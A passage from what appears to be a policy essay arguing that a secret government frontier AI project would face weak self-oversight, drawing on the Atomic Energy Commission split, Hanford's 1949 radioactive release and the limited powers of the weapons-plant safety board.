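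The danger would remain if the project were private, because Chinese military leaders who feared an American superintelligence would fear it whoever owned it. But an official programme with a public goal of beating China would make the threat look more deliberate and leave Washington less room to negotiate limits. The case against a race is therefore stronger than the case against public ownership. A government project could in principle exist to enforce a limit, though the commission recommended the opposite.

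### When the government inspects itself

If the federal government ran its own frontier AI project, it would have to oversee itself, as it once did with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics complained that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

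The split did not cover the government's own weapons plants, which mostly continued to inspect themselves in secret. One of these plants, Hanford, had deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in December 1949 as part of a military experiment. People living downwind learned about it in 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of old records. Cleaning up the site will take decades more.

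A secret AI project would have the same problem. Its managers could ignore an alert, as OpenAI's staff did, but no outside company like Hugging Face would disclose the break-in, no attorney general would sue and no journalist would see the messages. Congress would need inspectors with security clearances who did not answer to the project's managers and could stop its work. Congress did not create an independent safety board for the weapons plants until 1988, and that board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject.
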